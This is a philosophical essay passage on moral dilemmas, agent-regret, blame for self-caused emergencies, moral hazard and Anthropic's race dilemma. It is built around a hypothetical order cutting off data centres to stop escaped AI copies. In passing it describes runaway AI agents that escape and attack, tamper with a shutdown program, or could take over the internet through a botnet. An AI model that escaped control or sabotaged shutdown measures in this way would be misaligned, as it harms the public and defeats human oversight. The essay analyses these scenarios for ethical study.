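Sayre-McCord (2013) points out in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* that whether there is anything left to dispute depends on what "wrong" means. He counts an act as wrong only if it warrants something like blame, condemnation or guilt. If "wrong" means that the authorities would deserve condemnation whether or not they sent the order, the dispute is serious. If it means only that something terrible has happened to people who had a claim against it, almost everyone can agree. Tessman's position is nearer to this milder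 one than her language suggests, since she denies that blame or guilt is quite right for a failure nobody could avoid.

### What would make the data-centre order a dilemma

The order would put the authorities in a true dilemma only if they had a duty to stop the attack as well as a duty not to kill the patients. A government plausibly has both, because protecting people from attack is one of its main jobs. A private company that controlled the mechanism might have no duty to save 3,000 strangers by killing 30 others, in which case it could permissibly leave the mechanism alone and would not be in a dilemma.

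There must also be no option that fulfils both duties, such as exempting the servers that hospitals rely on. It can be particularly hard to tell whether such an option exists when the measure is unverified, because nobody knows exactly which services will fail.

Even when no such option exists, the situation is a dilemma only if neither duty overrides the other. For a threshold deontologist, the duty to stop the attack overrides the duty not to kill if the order saves enough people for each one it kills, and the order is then a justified harm. Otherwise, the duty not to kill overrides the duty to stop the attack. At the threshold, the two duties may be evenly balanced, but this need not be a dilemma, because the authorities might be permitted to choose either option.

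A true dilemma therefore probably requires a duty that other considerations cannot outweigh, and Tessman believes that some duties are of this kind. She could reasonably count the duty to the patients among them because, according to Carbonell, she thinks that political leaders must secure every citizen's basic capabilities, such as those that depend on health, even when they lack the resources. But this makes dilemmas very common. Every health budget leaves some people without treatment that would have saved them, and Tessman accepts that officials who make such trade-offs often break non-negotiable requirements. If health ministers face a dilemma whenever they set a budget, the objection is not specific to emergencies or untested measures.

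The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes dilemmas that one person faces from conflicts between two people's duties, which are easily mistaken for them. Suppose an official has a duty to cut off a data centre and a hospital engineer has a duty to keep it running. Each can do what they ought to do, but they cannot both succeed. Neither has to do wrong, though a well-designed emergency plan would settle in advance which of them should give way.

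If the authorities were in a moral dilemma, that would give them no reason to leave the patients' servers on, because every option would be wrong, including doing nothing. People who dislike a drastic measure may raise the dilemma objection only against that measure, as if waiting would not also be wrong. In that case, their real argument is that killing is worse than letting die, or that the measure is not the best option, and they should make that argument directly.

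If the authorities can rank the wrongs, believing that they are in a dilemma should not change what they do. When they know that sending the order would result in 30 deaths and withholding it in 3,000, they should send it. But the belief could make a bad decision more likely if officials reason that they will be guilty anyway and might as well take the easier course.

The belief that every option would be wrong should have more influence on decisions made years earlier. Marcus says we should arrange institutions so that duties do not conflict, which is a reason to pay for local copies of hospital records beyond the lives they would save. On Gardiner's view, a government that fails to take such precautions may also force its successors to make a choice that stains their lives. It is hard to say how much extra spending these reasons justify, since the lives saved would probably justify the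 copies already.

People would also judge the decision differently afterwards. If the order was a justified harm, an inquiry could find that the officials acted rightly but that the government still owes the families an explanation and compensation. If it was a dilemma, the inquiry could find that the officials made the best decision open to them but still wronged the 30 patients. Svoboda thinks people can take the patients' deaths just as seriously without finding that the officials wronged them, provided the officials feel agent-regret.

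## Agent-regret after a justified decision

Suppose the authorities were right to send the cut-off order. The attack stops and, as they expected, 30 hospital patients die. The minister who signed the order tells a colleague next morning that she slept well and has nothing to feel bad about, because the numbers were clear. Many people who agree with her decision would still think there was something wrong with her. Svoboda thinks the minister lacks agent-regret.

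### The driver who killed a child

Bernard Williams introduced the term "agent-regret" in his essay "Moral Luck", which Information Philosopher reproduces. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from anyone who merely saw it happen, even a passenger in the cab. Friends will rightly try to comfort him by saying it wasn't his fault, but they would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

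Anyone who knows of an event can feel a bystander's regret, the painful thought that things would have been better if it had not happened. People can feel agent-regret only about their own actions, or actions they took part in, and it often makes them want to do something for those they harmed. Williams suggests asking whether insurance would do just as well as their own help. If a driver's unease about an accident would end once he heard that an insurer had paid the victim's family, he regards the accident much as an outsider would.

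Remorse and guilt involve the belief that one has done something wrong or bad. Scarre (2017), in *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret*, matches each of these feelings with a typical thought, and adds repentance, which includes a resolve never to do such a thing again. The careful driver has nothing to repent. *Cousins of Regret* accepts that people can often tell such feelings apart, but argues that the distinctions are not very deep and that some attitudes to past actions fit none of these categories easily. The distinctions still matter in public life, because a minister can express agent-regret for an order without admitting, as remorse would, that it was wrong.

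Agent-regret also does not require wishing that one had chosen otherwise. The driver wishes he had taken another road, but the minister does not wish she had let the attack continue. Williams held that regret always includes a wish that things had been different, for instance that one had not had to act as one did. It need not include a wish that one had acted differently, all things considered.

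*Reasons for Regret* disagrees with Williams and argues that the central thought is "how much better if I had done otherwise". If so, a minister who would send the same order again could hardly feel agent-regret about sending it, though she might feel it about not testing the mechanism a year earlier. Williams's view seems closer to experience. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life can be sorry she had to do it and still be sure she would do it again.

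### Whether the feeling is rational

*Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, by the philosopher Jordan MacKenzie, examines how the driver's self-reproach and his wish to make amends can be defensible if people are not morally responsible for what they cannot control. MacKenzie argues that these responses make sense as part of a social practice that helps people deal with bad luck. Williams thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings, because people could not keep their identity as agents if they detached themselves from everything they did unintentionally.

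*Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) considers whether the feeling might be irrational and still good to have. The driver chose to drive and benefits from driving, so it seems fair that he should bear some of the cost, although insurance could cover that. He also can't be sure he was faultless, since people judge themselves leniently, and failing to make amends he owes would be worse than making amends he doesn't owe. The parents may also blame him for a while, and it would be cruel to argue with them during that time.

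Officials who deploy an unverified measure may doubt their own innocence, much as the driver does. If the measure had been well tested, they could point to the tests, but without that evidence they may never know whether a one-day trial would have revealed which hospitals were going to fail. If they feel uneasy, they may be responding to a real possibility that they were at fault, and an inquiry would help more than reassurance.

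Sussman thinks we still need to explain why the driver feels that he *personally* must make amends. He argues that bad luck made the driver and the child enemies. As the lorry approaches, the driver is an innocent threat to the child, who may use force to stop him. In Sussman's deliberately odd example, she may fire a rocket launcher at the lorry, and the driver may shoot back. Once the danger is over, the driver and her parents need to acknowledge together that normal moral relations have resumed. They have no special ritual for this, so they borrow the forms of apology. The driver asks for forgiveness, expecting the parents to say that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman compares this to offering to pay for dinner with his father, who is much richer and always insists on paying. The offer is still sincere, because he would pay if his father let him.

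The cut-off order could create a similar conflict. If Sussman is right, a hospital engineer might be entitled to protect her patients by resisting the order, even though the authorities were entitled to send it. They would be opponents for a few hours, though neither had done wrong, and afterwards they would have to work together again.

In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Wojtowicz worries that Sussman and MacKenzie treat the driver too much like a wrongdoer. He discusses a real woman, known as Patricia, who hit and killed a motorcyclist after the sun blinded her. She grew impatient with friends who told her it was "just an accident", and wrote to the state's attorney asking him to put her away. Wojtowicz suggests that her friends made the death sound like something that had just happened, whereas punishment would at least have recognised that she did it. But it would also have falsely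 implied that she had done wrong, and treating accidents like crimes makes real wrongdoing seem less important.

*How Should One Feel?* (2002), a dissertation on moral dilemmas, argues that a truly admirable person would not feel guilt, remorse or regret about acting in one, contrary to the common assumption that these are the right responses. This is a problem for Svoboda, who needs the minister's lack of regret to be a fault and not just unusual. He could reply with Sussman's point that even if agent-regret is irrational, a person who never feels it is more likely to be complacent or arrogant than perfectly rational.

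### The Satisfied and the Tentative Geoengineer

Svoboda imagines a Satisfied Geoengineer, who accepts the lesser evil argument and helps to cool the planet. He reasons that there is nothing morally suspect about this because it is the best option. He gives no thought to the failure to cut emissions that made the scheme necessary, to the harm it does, or to what taking part may mean for his own life.

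The Tentative Geoengineer would much prefer to cut emissions, knows that geoengineering could cause serious harm, and would use it only if it was too late for anything better. Svoboda never says that this person feels agent-regret, and someone can acknowledge a moral problem without being troubled by it, but the Tentative Geoengineer is at least aware of what there is to regret.

In the data-centre example, the minister who slept well is a satisfied operator. A tentative operator would say that the government should have tested the mechanism years ago, that hospitals should have been able to manage without the network, and that the order will probably kill people. She would send it too if nothing better were available. She might be more likely to look for hospitals to exempt, but if neither operator found any, both would send the same order to the same sites.

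Svoboda gives two grounds for regretting a justified deployment. One is the past wrongdoing that made it necessary, which he thinks people should regret even if they had no part in it. The other is the harm and injustice that the deployment causes. The harm is the better ground because agent-regret concerns a person's own actions. An official who had no part in years of neglect can regret the neglect only as any other citizen can, though she can also regret having had to act because of it. Officials who did share in the neglect may also be liable for it, which is a separate matter.

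On this account, agent-regret is no reason against deployment, since a measure can be permissible, or even obligatory, and still be something to regret. The moral dilemma objection gets much of its appeal from a sense that something is morally amiss when people deploy such a measure, especially cheerfully. If agent-regret explains that sense, the deployment need not have been wrong. Svoboda reasonably says that this undercuts much of the motivation for the objection. It does not prove that dilemmas are impossible or that any particular measure is the best option.

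It also leaves part of Gardiner's view unanswered. His "marring evil" is a judgement about a person's life, whereas agent-regret is a feeling. Someone who thinks Sophie's choice stained her life will not be satisfied to hear that she should regret it, because the lorry driver should feel regret too, and hardly anyone thinks the accident made his life morally worse.

### What the victims can say

Agent-regret is about the person who acted, but the patients' families may care little about how the minister feels. They may want the government to admit that it did something to *them*. In "Moral Luck", Williams says that people can approve of a political decision while those it cheated, used or injured still have a justified complaint. The injured may refuse a justification that everyone else accepts, and he thinks it patronising to say that they are too closely involved to see the truth.

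Sussman is less sympathetic to such complaints. He describes a doctor who rightly leaves one patient to treat several others, and thinks this patient's anger is understandable but unjustified. Even so, the doctor may owe him an explanation of why his needs seemed less pressing. She may also have to listen to his protests without defending herself and make extra efforts to help him later. The families in the data-centre example have a stronger case, because the authorities cut off a service that was keeping people alive, whereas the doctor only failed to help.

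Svoboda is right that causing harm or injustice is bad even when it is justified, but that does not show who is owed anything. A drought is bad for everyone who cares about the people suffering from it, but only the sufferers have a claim against whoever caused it.

A distinction from the philosophy of rights can fill this gap. To *infringe* a right is to override it, with or without a good enough reason, and to *violate* it is to override it wrongly. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the furniture. Nobody can replace a dead patient, but the families may still have a claim to whatever amends are possible. Svoboda could accept all of this and still say that the order was permissible.

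### Whether regret is too cheap

Svoboda writes that people can hold that some action ought to be taken, "provided that we feel agent-regret when appropriate". Read literally, this makes the feeling a condition of the judgement. That condition would be far too easy to meet, because officials who wanted to send the order anyway could send it and appear regretful.

His argument doesn't depend on that reading. The minister's regret would not make her order justified, just as the driver's regret does not make the driving careful. Whether the order is permissible depends on the other options and on what she owes the people it affects, not on whether she feels as she should about it.

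Real agent-regret affects what people do, though a critic may reply that it makes no difference. Someone who has it is willing to give something up to make amends, and is not content to let an insurer pay. Observers can look for evidence of it in whether the minister meets the families and whether the next budget funds hospital backups. If a company releases a risky model, says it regrets having to keep up with a careless rival, and four months later does the same thing with the same excuse, observers can reasonably doubt that anyone there regretted the first release very much.

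People can also feel too much regret. Williams accepts that regret can become irrational and self-punishing, and Scarre says it should help people act more wisely in future, not stop them from acting. If an official were so haunted by 30 deaths that she could not send a second order when it was needed, she would be a danger to the public.

### Harm that people foresee

Unlike the lorry driver, who killed by accident, the authorities knew that the order would kill about 30 people. In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz cites Marcia Baron and others in noting that agent-regret seems to arise both after accidents and after choices that people know in advance they will lament. His example of such a choice is Agamemnon's, between sacrificing his daughter and abandoning his war. Wojtowicz mostly sets these choices aside because they raise the further problem of dirty hands, the idea that leaders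 must sometimes do wrong for a greater good.

Williams used the term "agent-regret" for some deliberate choices too. He wrote that when two courses of action are each morally required, even the better one leaves agent-regret about something voluntarily done. So Svoboda is not misusing the idea. But the example of the driver makes a justified deployment look more innocent than it is, because the driver had no chance to warn the child, while the authorities could telephone the hospitals first.

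People who use an unverified measure are often between the driver and Agamemnon, because they know it may kill someone but not whether it will. A closer comparison is an ambulance driver who speeds to save a patient and kills a pedestrian. She knew speeding made such an accident more likely. She should feel agent-regret if she used her siren and went no faster than she had good reason to, but guilt if she had ignored a warning about her brakes. Whether officials should feel agent-regret or guilt also depends largely on how they used the time they had.

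### Expecting regret in advance

People deciding whether to act can also ask how they will feel afterwards. White (2017) distinguishes feeling regret now about an action one expects to take from expecting to regret it later. Either might seem like a sign that something is wrong with the option.

If agent-regret is fitting even after the best choice, expecting to feel it does not show that the choice is bad. The authorities have already counted the 30 deaths against the order. If they also count the regret those deaths will warrant, they count the deaths twice.

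What the regret would be about still matters. If the minister expects to think "30 people died", she has learned nothing new, but if she expects to think "we never rang the children's hospital", she should ring it now. Vague unease is harder to assess, but it can be a sign of a problem that nobody can describe yet. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, some expert testers correctly felt that the model was slightly off.

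A minister whose only aim was to avoid agent-regret would be biased towards doing nothing. Sussman argues that agent-regret attaches mainly to actions, because people usually become a threat to someone by doing something. The minister might therefore let 3,000 people die to avoid killing 30. Sussman allows exceptions when others would have been entitled to force the person to act, as when a homeowner who reasonably fears attack refuses to let a stranger in to call an ambulance. A government that controls the only means of stopping an attack may be in a similar position, and if so, it can't escape agent-regret by waiting.

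### Firms, governments and AI systems

Scarre contrasts real regret, which is painful, with formal regret, as when the prime minister "regrets" that she cannot meet you. On most views a ministry or a company has no feelings, so all its regrets are formal. The people who work there can feel agent-regret, because it extends to collective actions they took part in.

Organisations can make agent-regret easy to avoid. Firing squads often load one gun with a blank, so that each rifleman can tell himself he did not kill the prisoner. Wojtowicz uses this practice to show that people can regret their own part in a death even when they approve of it. An emergency procedure might have the same effect if one official confirms the attack, another approves the order and a third sends it, because each can think that somebody else made the decision.

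Sometimes they will be partly right. In *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, Coeckelbergh (2010) discusses engineering disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He argues that it is inappropriate to hold individuals, or groups treated as individuals, fully morally responsible when many people share in an action whose consequences none of them fully controls or understands. This is a good reason to be careful about blame, but it doesn't help a family that wants to know why a patient died.

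An organisation can do most of what regret would lead a decent person to do, whatever its staff feel. After the order, the government could publish what it knew at the time, which sites it cut off and who was harmed. It could compensate the families without requiring proof of fault, restore the services it interrupted, and pay for the backups that would have kept the patients alive. Outsiders can check whether it has done these things, and a court or parliament can require them, which is a great advantage over relying on feelings.

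Apology is more difficult, because officials who believe they acted rightly would be lying if they apologised for doing wrong. They can honestly say that the government's order caused the deaths, that the patients had done nothing to deserve this, and that they are sorry. It also matters who says it. Sussman remarks that a statement from his department head could not satisfy his need to apologise to a student he had insulted. A press release would probably not satisfy the minister's need either. Wojtowicz suggests looking to tort law, which deals largely with compensation for harm, and to restorative justice, in which those who caused harm meet those who suffered it.

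An AI system can write a moving apology, but that is very weak evidence that it feels anything. Scarre assumes that the person who regrets an action is the one who performed it. With an AI system, it is unclear who would feel the regret, because thousands of copies of a model may be running at once, and the developer may have replaced it with a newer version before an inquiry begins. A system could still keep an accurate record of its actions and help to restore the servers. The people who deployed it would be responsible for compensation and apology.

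### Leaving the choice to a machine

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes good to leave such painful choices to a machine. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can fully reconcile, so that every option leaves some moral taint. He thinks such choices are common, especially when governments allocate scarce resources.

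Danaher describes three ways of coping. *Illusionists* convince themselves that the choice was not tragic, as the Satisfied Geoengineer does. People who practise *responsibilisation* make the choice themselves and live with it, which can build moral character but also leads to distress and unfair blame. Others use *delegation*, passing the choice to someone else, who may then suffer instead. His example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to.

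As far as anyone can tell, machines do not suffer in this way. Delegating a decision to one may create a responsibility gap, in which the machine causes harm but neither it nor any person is responsible. Most writers want to close such gaps, but Danaher thinks people should sometimes welcome them, because it is often unfair to blame anyone for how a tragic choice turned out. In the data-centre example, the authorities could let a program choose which sites to cut off, so that no official has to choose which hospitals to put at risk.

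The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and something goes wrong, they still chose to use the machine. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making the choice oneself would not have been. Two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field may do well to ask an arbitrator, and they are then not to blame for where the arbitrator draws the line. This is a fair reply about blame, but the government is not in the farmers' position, because the patients never agreed to let its program decide.

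Companies might also use a machine to hide their part in a decision, which critics call agency laundering. They accuse Facebook of doing this by blaming a complex algorithm for helping advertisers target antisemites. Danaher accepts the danger, and wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. If serious and unexpected harm follows, he would have a social insurance fund compensate the victims without making any individual liable.

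He would delegate only to a system that people are confident is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-offs. This condition is hard to meet in an AI emergency. If nobody has tested the program that chooses the sites, the authorities would be relying on two unverified measures instead of one, and the runaway copies might be able to tamper with the program. Speed is probably a better reason to delegate than sparing officials regret, since a program can act before a minister can be reached. A coin toss would spare the official just as well when the only question is which of two similar hospitals to risk.

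Danaher concedes that machines can make tragic choices more visible, because programmers may have to state exactly how much weight each consideration gets. But he replies that people can design a system to hide its trade-offs, and that this is sometimes better because it spares them the burden of choosing. Hiding the trade-offs would be a mistake for the cut-off order. A review in Jotwell notes that Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability, so a government could accept his view of blame and still pay the families. But the families would also be entitled to ask why the program cut off their hospital's data centre, and nobody could tell them if its designers had hidden the trade-offs.

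## Emergencies that the deployer helped to cause

The minister who sent the cut-off order did not cause the attack. Suppose instead that the company that built the runaway model controls the mechanism, and that the copies escaped because the company skipped a security review to release the model a month sooner. The attack will still kill 3,000 people unless the company sends the order, and 30 patients will die if it does. The company says it has no choice. Many people who would accept this from the minister will find it hard to accept from the company, although the order and its results are the same.

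The company faces a **self-caused emergency**, an emergency that exists because the people now claiming the right to take exceptional measures acted wrongly or recklessly earlier.

### What the earlier fault changes

People who object to the company's plea may think the company has forfeited the right to send the order, so sending it would be wrong. They may accept that the company should send the order but blame it for skipping the review. Or they may think it now has duties the minister never had, such as paying for the harm out of its own funds. Someone can accept one of these claims without the others.

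Forfeiture is hard to defend when the emergency threatens other people. A rule that stopped the company from saving the 3,000 people in danger would make them suffer because the company skipped the review. Forfeiture is easier to defend when the danger threatens only the person who caused it. For example, a man who is losing a fight he started may not injure a bystander to escape, even if the bystander would be hurt less than he would.

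Blaming the deployer for helping to cause the emergency is much easier to defend. An arsonist who goes back into the burning house to rescue a child is right to go in, but is still to blame for starting the fire.

Extra duties can still make the cut-off order wrong, because people at fault must accept losses that nobody could demand of a bystander. Suppose the developer could also stop the attack by wiping every machine it owns, which would harm no patients but would bankrupt it. A firm that had no part in the escape might be allowed to refuse, but the developer could not, so the cut-off order would no longer be its best available option.

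### How criminal law handles it

American lawyers have worked on this problem in detail. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a model statute published by the American Law Institute in 1962 and drawn on by many states, contains a **choice-of-evils defence**. It justifies breaking the law when the person believes this is necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm is greater than the one the law is meant to prevent. Someone who burns a farmer's field to stop a forest fire from reaching a town could use this defence.

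Under Section 3.02(2), people who recklessly or negligently caused the situation lose the defence only for offences that require no more fault than they showed. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

Suppose a camper started the forest fire, and a farmhand died when the camper burned the field. If the camper was negligent about the campfire, he loses the choice-of-evils defence to a charge of negligent homicide but keeps it against manslaughter, which requires recklessness. If he was reckless about the campfire, he loses it for manslaughter too. Either way, he keeps it against a charge of deliberately destroying the field. Under New York's version, he would lose the defence completely, because it requires that the emergency arose through no fault of the person claiming it.

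The same subsection applies to people who were reckless or negligent in judging that they had to act. It would cover the minister who believed an anonymous post, and perhaps officials who had time for a one-day trial of the order but did not run one.

Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, proposed an alternative in 1985. The camper would keep the defence for burning the field, since burning it was the right thing to do, but would be punished for causing the fire. The punishment would depend on his state of mind, when he caused the fire, about the field being burned. If he had started the fire as a pretext for burning an enemy's field, he could be convicted of burning the field intentionally. If he was careless with his campfire and should have realised that someone might have to burn a field, he would be liable for negligence.

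Robinson's approach seems better because it is right about what the camper should do at every stage. The camper should not start the fire but, after starting it, should save the town. New York's rule would justify a passer-by who helped to burn the field, but not the camper standing next to him.

For the AI company, this would mean that the order was justified but skipping the review might still be a crime, depending on what the company knew at the time. Prosecutors would have to prove what it knew and that skipping the review led to the deaths. A company that wrote down the danger would be easier to convict of recklessness than one that deliberately avoided looking for it, so the law would need to punish negligence as well. No court has yet decided a case like this, but the same reasoning can guide civil claims and ordinary moral blame.

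### What those at fault owe

Gardiner uses the idea of extra duties against the argument for arming the future with geoengineering. He points out that the people who may one day have to choose will probably belong to a later generation, although the argument's defenders call them "we", and that the present generation's failure to cut emissions will have put them in that position. When someone's wrongdoing puts others in a terrible position, we do not usually think it enough for the wrongdoer to offer them an evil way out.

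He suggests that people at fault must also help their victims find better alternatives, and compensate them if those alternatives are costly or harmful. For climate change, this might require an assistance and refugee programme large enough to serve as a global safety net. People at fault may even have to take greater risks themselves. If the threat is extreme, he says, the present generation might have to try risky geoengineering on itself so that its descendants do not have to.

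An AI developer that gives the government a cut-off mechanism still has further obligations. It might have to pay for hospitals to keep local copies of their records. It might also have to test the mechanism on its own data centres, disrupting its own customers, before anyone tries it on servers that patients depend on.

Gardiner thinks people bear even heavier burdens when they let a crisis develop partly because they know that others will have to step in. He imagines someone who does this for modest benefits and thinks they would owe punitive as well as compensatory damages. A company that released a model early because it expected the government to shut down the data centres if anything went wrong would fit this description.

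Gardiner also finds it odd that people could be obliged to prepare the lesser evil while refusing every better option, and he calls the sense in which they are required to prepare "sharply attenuated". This is a fair criticism of their character, but it gives future victims no reason to want the preparation stopped. Similarly, a landlord who refuses to repair dangerous wiring should still install a fire escape.

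### Whether a remedy weakens prevention

The fire escape would be a worse idea if installing it made the landlord less likely to repair the wiring. Economists call this **moral hazard**, when people take less care because they expect protection from the consequences. Gardiner adds that research into geoengineering might weaken efforts to adapt to climate change as well as efforts to prevent it, which would make any catastrophe worse. Similarly, hospitals that trusted the cut-off mechanism might decide they did not need to prepare for an attack, and would then be less able to survive the order.

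Moral hazard matters more when the remedy is less effective. If a remedy halves the expected harm of an emergency, it is worthwhile unless it more than doubles the chance of one. If it reduces the expected harm by only 20%, a 25% rise in the chance of an emergency cancels the benefit. Unverified measures are especially vulnerable to this problem because people may relax as if a measure worked well when it hardly works at all.

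Researchers have tested whether hearing about climate engineering makes people less willing to act on emissions. In a German experiment published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues told some of their more than 650 participants about injecting particles into the stratosphere, then gave everyone a real chance to pay for carbon offsets. Those who had heard about the technique did more to offset emissions than the others, apparently because they saw it as a threat. Todd Cherry and colleagues asked Americans in 2021 how they would vote on a carbon tax, and found no sign that information about solar geoengineering reduced support.

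Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) studied 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Participants who had read about geoengineering were less divided along cultural lines over whether evidence of climate change was valid than those who had read about stricter emissions limits. Accepting the evidence does not guarantee support for cutting emissions, though people who dismiss it are unlikely to support cuts.

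Other experiments were less reassuring. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that the effect depended on how they described geoengineering to Americans. When they presented it as a major solution, participants worried less about climate change and were less supportive of emissions cuts. Presenting it as disastrous also reduced support for cuts, and a more moderate description weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In a British experiment by Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon (2014), people who were sceptical about climate change, or who cared more about wealth and status, were more likely to agree that the prospect of geoengineering would make them less motivated to change their own behaviour.

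Talbot Andrews and colleagues (2022) ran an economic game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to reducing emissions. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they held back from using it even though everyone would have been better off with it.

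On balance, these experiments count against the claim that ordinary people relax as soon as they hear of a remedy. They provide much less evidence about organisations that profit from delay. An oil company can use geoengineering as an argument against a carbon tax whether or not it finds geoengineering reassuring. The AI equivalents are companies deciding when to release a model and governments deciding whether to let them, and there is no comparable experiment on these decisions. If a partial fix encouraged a company to release a dangerous model, that would be this kind of moral hazard.

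### When the people acting are not the people at fault

Svoboda gives a good reason not to assume that every climate emergency is self-caused. Such an emergency would be a self-imposed dilemma, like the incompatible promises to George and Terrence, only if the people who face it were the same people who wrongly caused it, and he doubts that they would be.

It is difficult to say who is at fault for climate change. People in the early twentieth century did not understand the risks well enough to have a duty to cut their emissions, and the global poor have no duty to cut emissions they need to survive. It is also unclear whether to blame individuals, companies or states. Even if everyone agreed on these questions, the emergency might fall on a later generation, or on a small island state that had emitted very little and could save its territory from the sea only by cooling the planet.

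Such a state's past would give nobody a reason to condemn it for acting. In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* (2013), Gardiner discusses the claim that desperate nations would be justified in using geoengineering and that developed nations ought to help them by researching it. He finds two versions of this argument inadequate, and adds that looking only at justification obscures other ethical questions. Those questions surely include who made the nations desperate.

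Svoboda's hardest case is a group in which only some members helped to cause the emergency. It seems unfair to call the whole group's action wrong because of what those members did earlier. But if the action is wrong only for them, the same deployment both is and is not morally wrong, which he finds very implausible.

This is less of a problem than he suggests, since the same action can be wrong for one participant and not for another. If two removal men carry a stolen painting out of a house and only one knows it is stolen, only he is a thief. The problem also arises only for someone who thinks that earlier fault makes the deployment wrong. On Robinson's approach, the deployment is permissible for everyone, and each member is separately responsible for what they did before. A small island state and a large oil producer could cool the planet together, and only the oil producer would owe compensation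 for having made the cooling necessary.

Svoboda's reply may apply less well to AI emergencies, because the emergency may follow the fault much sooner. The Hugging Face intrusion developed within a few months, and OpenAI, which was running the tests, was also the company that could stop them. Hugging Face was in the position of the small island state, defending itself against agents that another company had let loose.

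A company also keeps its identity when its staff change, so a new chief executive cannot disown last year's release as a new generation can disown its grandparents' emissions. But the people responding to a large AI emergency would probably differ in how much they had helped to cause it. The model's developer, the data centre owners and the officials who had declined to regulate might all have to act together, and some of the engineers they relied on might have joined too recently to have contributed to the emergency.

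### Building what one warns about

Anthropic is a hard case because its leaders warn about the danger, compete to build the systems that may cause it, and say that competing is part of the remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). His second is the Hugging Face intrusion.

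Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under his plan, training would continue, but outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

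He partly accepts the charge that developers helped to cause the problem. He writes that commercial pressure can make the risks worse, and that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face intrusion, though less severe. He says every leading developer should act as if the intrusion had happened to it.

He argues that abstaining would be worse, because if careful people do not build AI, humanity will lose its benefits or authoritarian powers will control it. He also argues that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has looked for a middle way, hoping to show that a careful company can succeed and so make its rivals compete on safety. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes a June post in which the company said that slowing down would be good, but that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave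 everyone less safe". Futurism's *Anthropic Scared, Calls for Global Freeze on AI Advances* reports that in the same post Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, and rejects the view that the odds are fixed. He concludes that when many others can build AI too, it matters a great deal who builds it and how.

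This argument is serious and has the same structure as Karnofsky's case for a careful developer. If rivals would build equally powerful systems at the same speed anyway, one company's withdrawal would only remove the most careful builder. The weak point is the assumption that rivals would move at the same speed, because a successful competitor makes the others hurry.

Suppose the rivals' systems have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the careful company stays out of the race. If it enters, the added haste raises that chance to 26 per cent, but rivals copy some of its safety methods, which cuts the risk by a quarter, to 19.5 per cent. The company's own system adds an independent risk of 2 per cent. The total is 1 − (0.805 × 0.98), or about 21 per cent, so the company should have stayed out. If its methods had cut the rivals' risk by a third, the total would have been about 19 per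 cent, and entering would have been right.

Now suppose the company has entered the race and is thinking of leaving. Its rivals will not slow down again if it leaves, and without its example they may drop the safety methods, which would raise the risk from 21 to 26 per cent, so staying is better. A company can therefore be right to stay in the race even if it was wrong to enter, and its argument for staying can be true partly because it entered. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why critics who blame Anthropic for speeding up the race and defenders who say that leaving now would make things worse may both be right.

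Some people inside the company have rejected its reasoning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that staff at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). By his account, they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, led a public attack on the company two months later. According to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that it is not a safe AI company. The statement came out on 18 November,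 the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Several moral philosophers signed the statement, including Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. So did Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, so the signatories are very unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement is also too short to address the claim about less careful rivals. Someone can consistently warn that a race is dangerous and believe that dropping out would make it worse.

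The accusation about weakened pledges is more damaging. Under a policy dating from 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company removed this commitment in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blog's writer found this reasoning sound and therefore worrying.

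### Moral corruption

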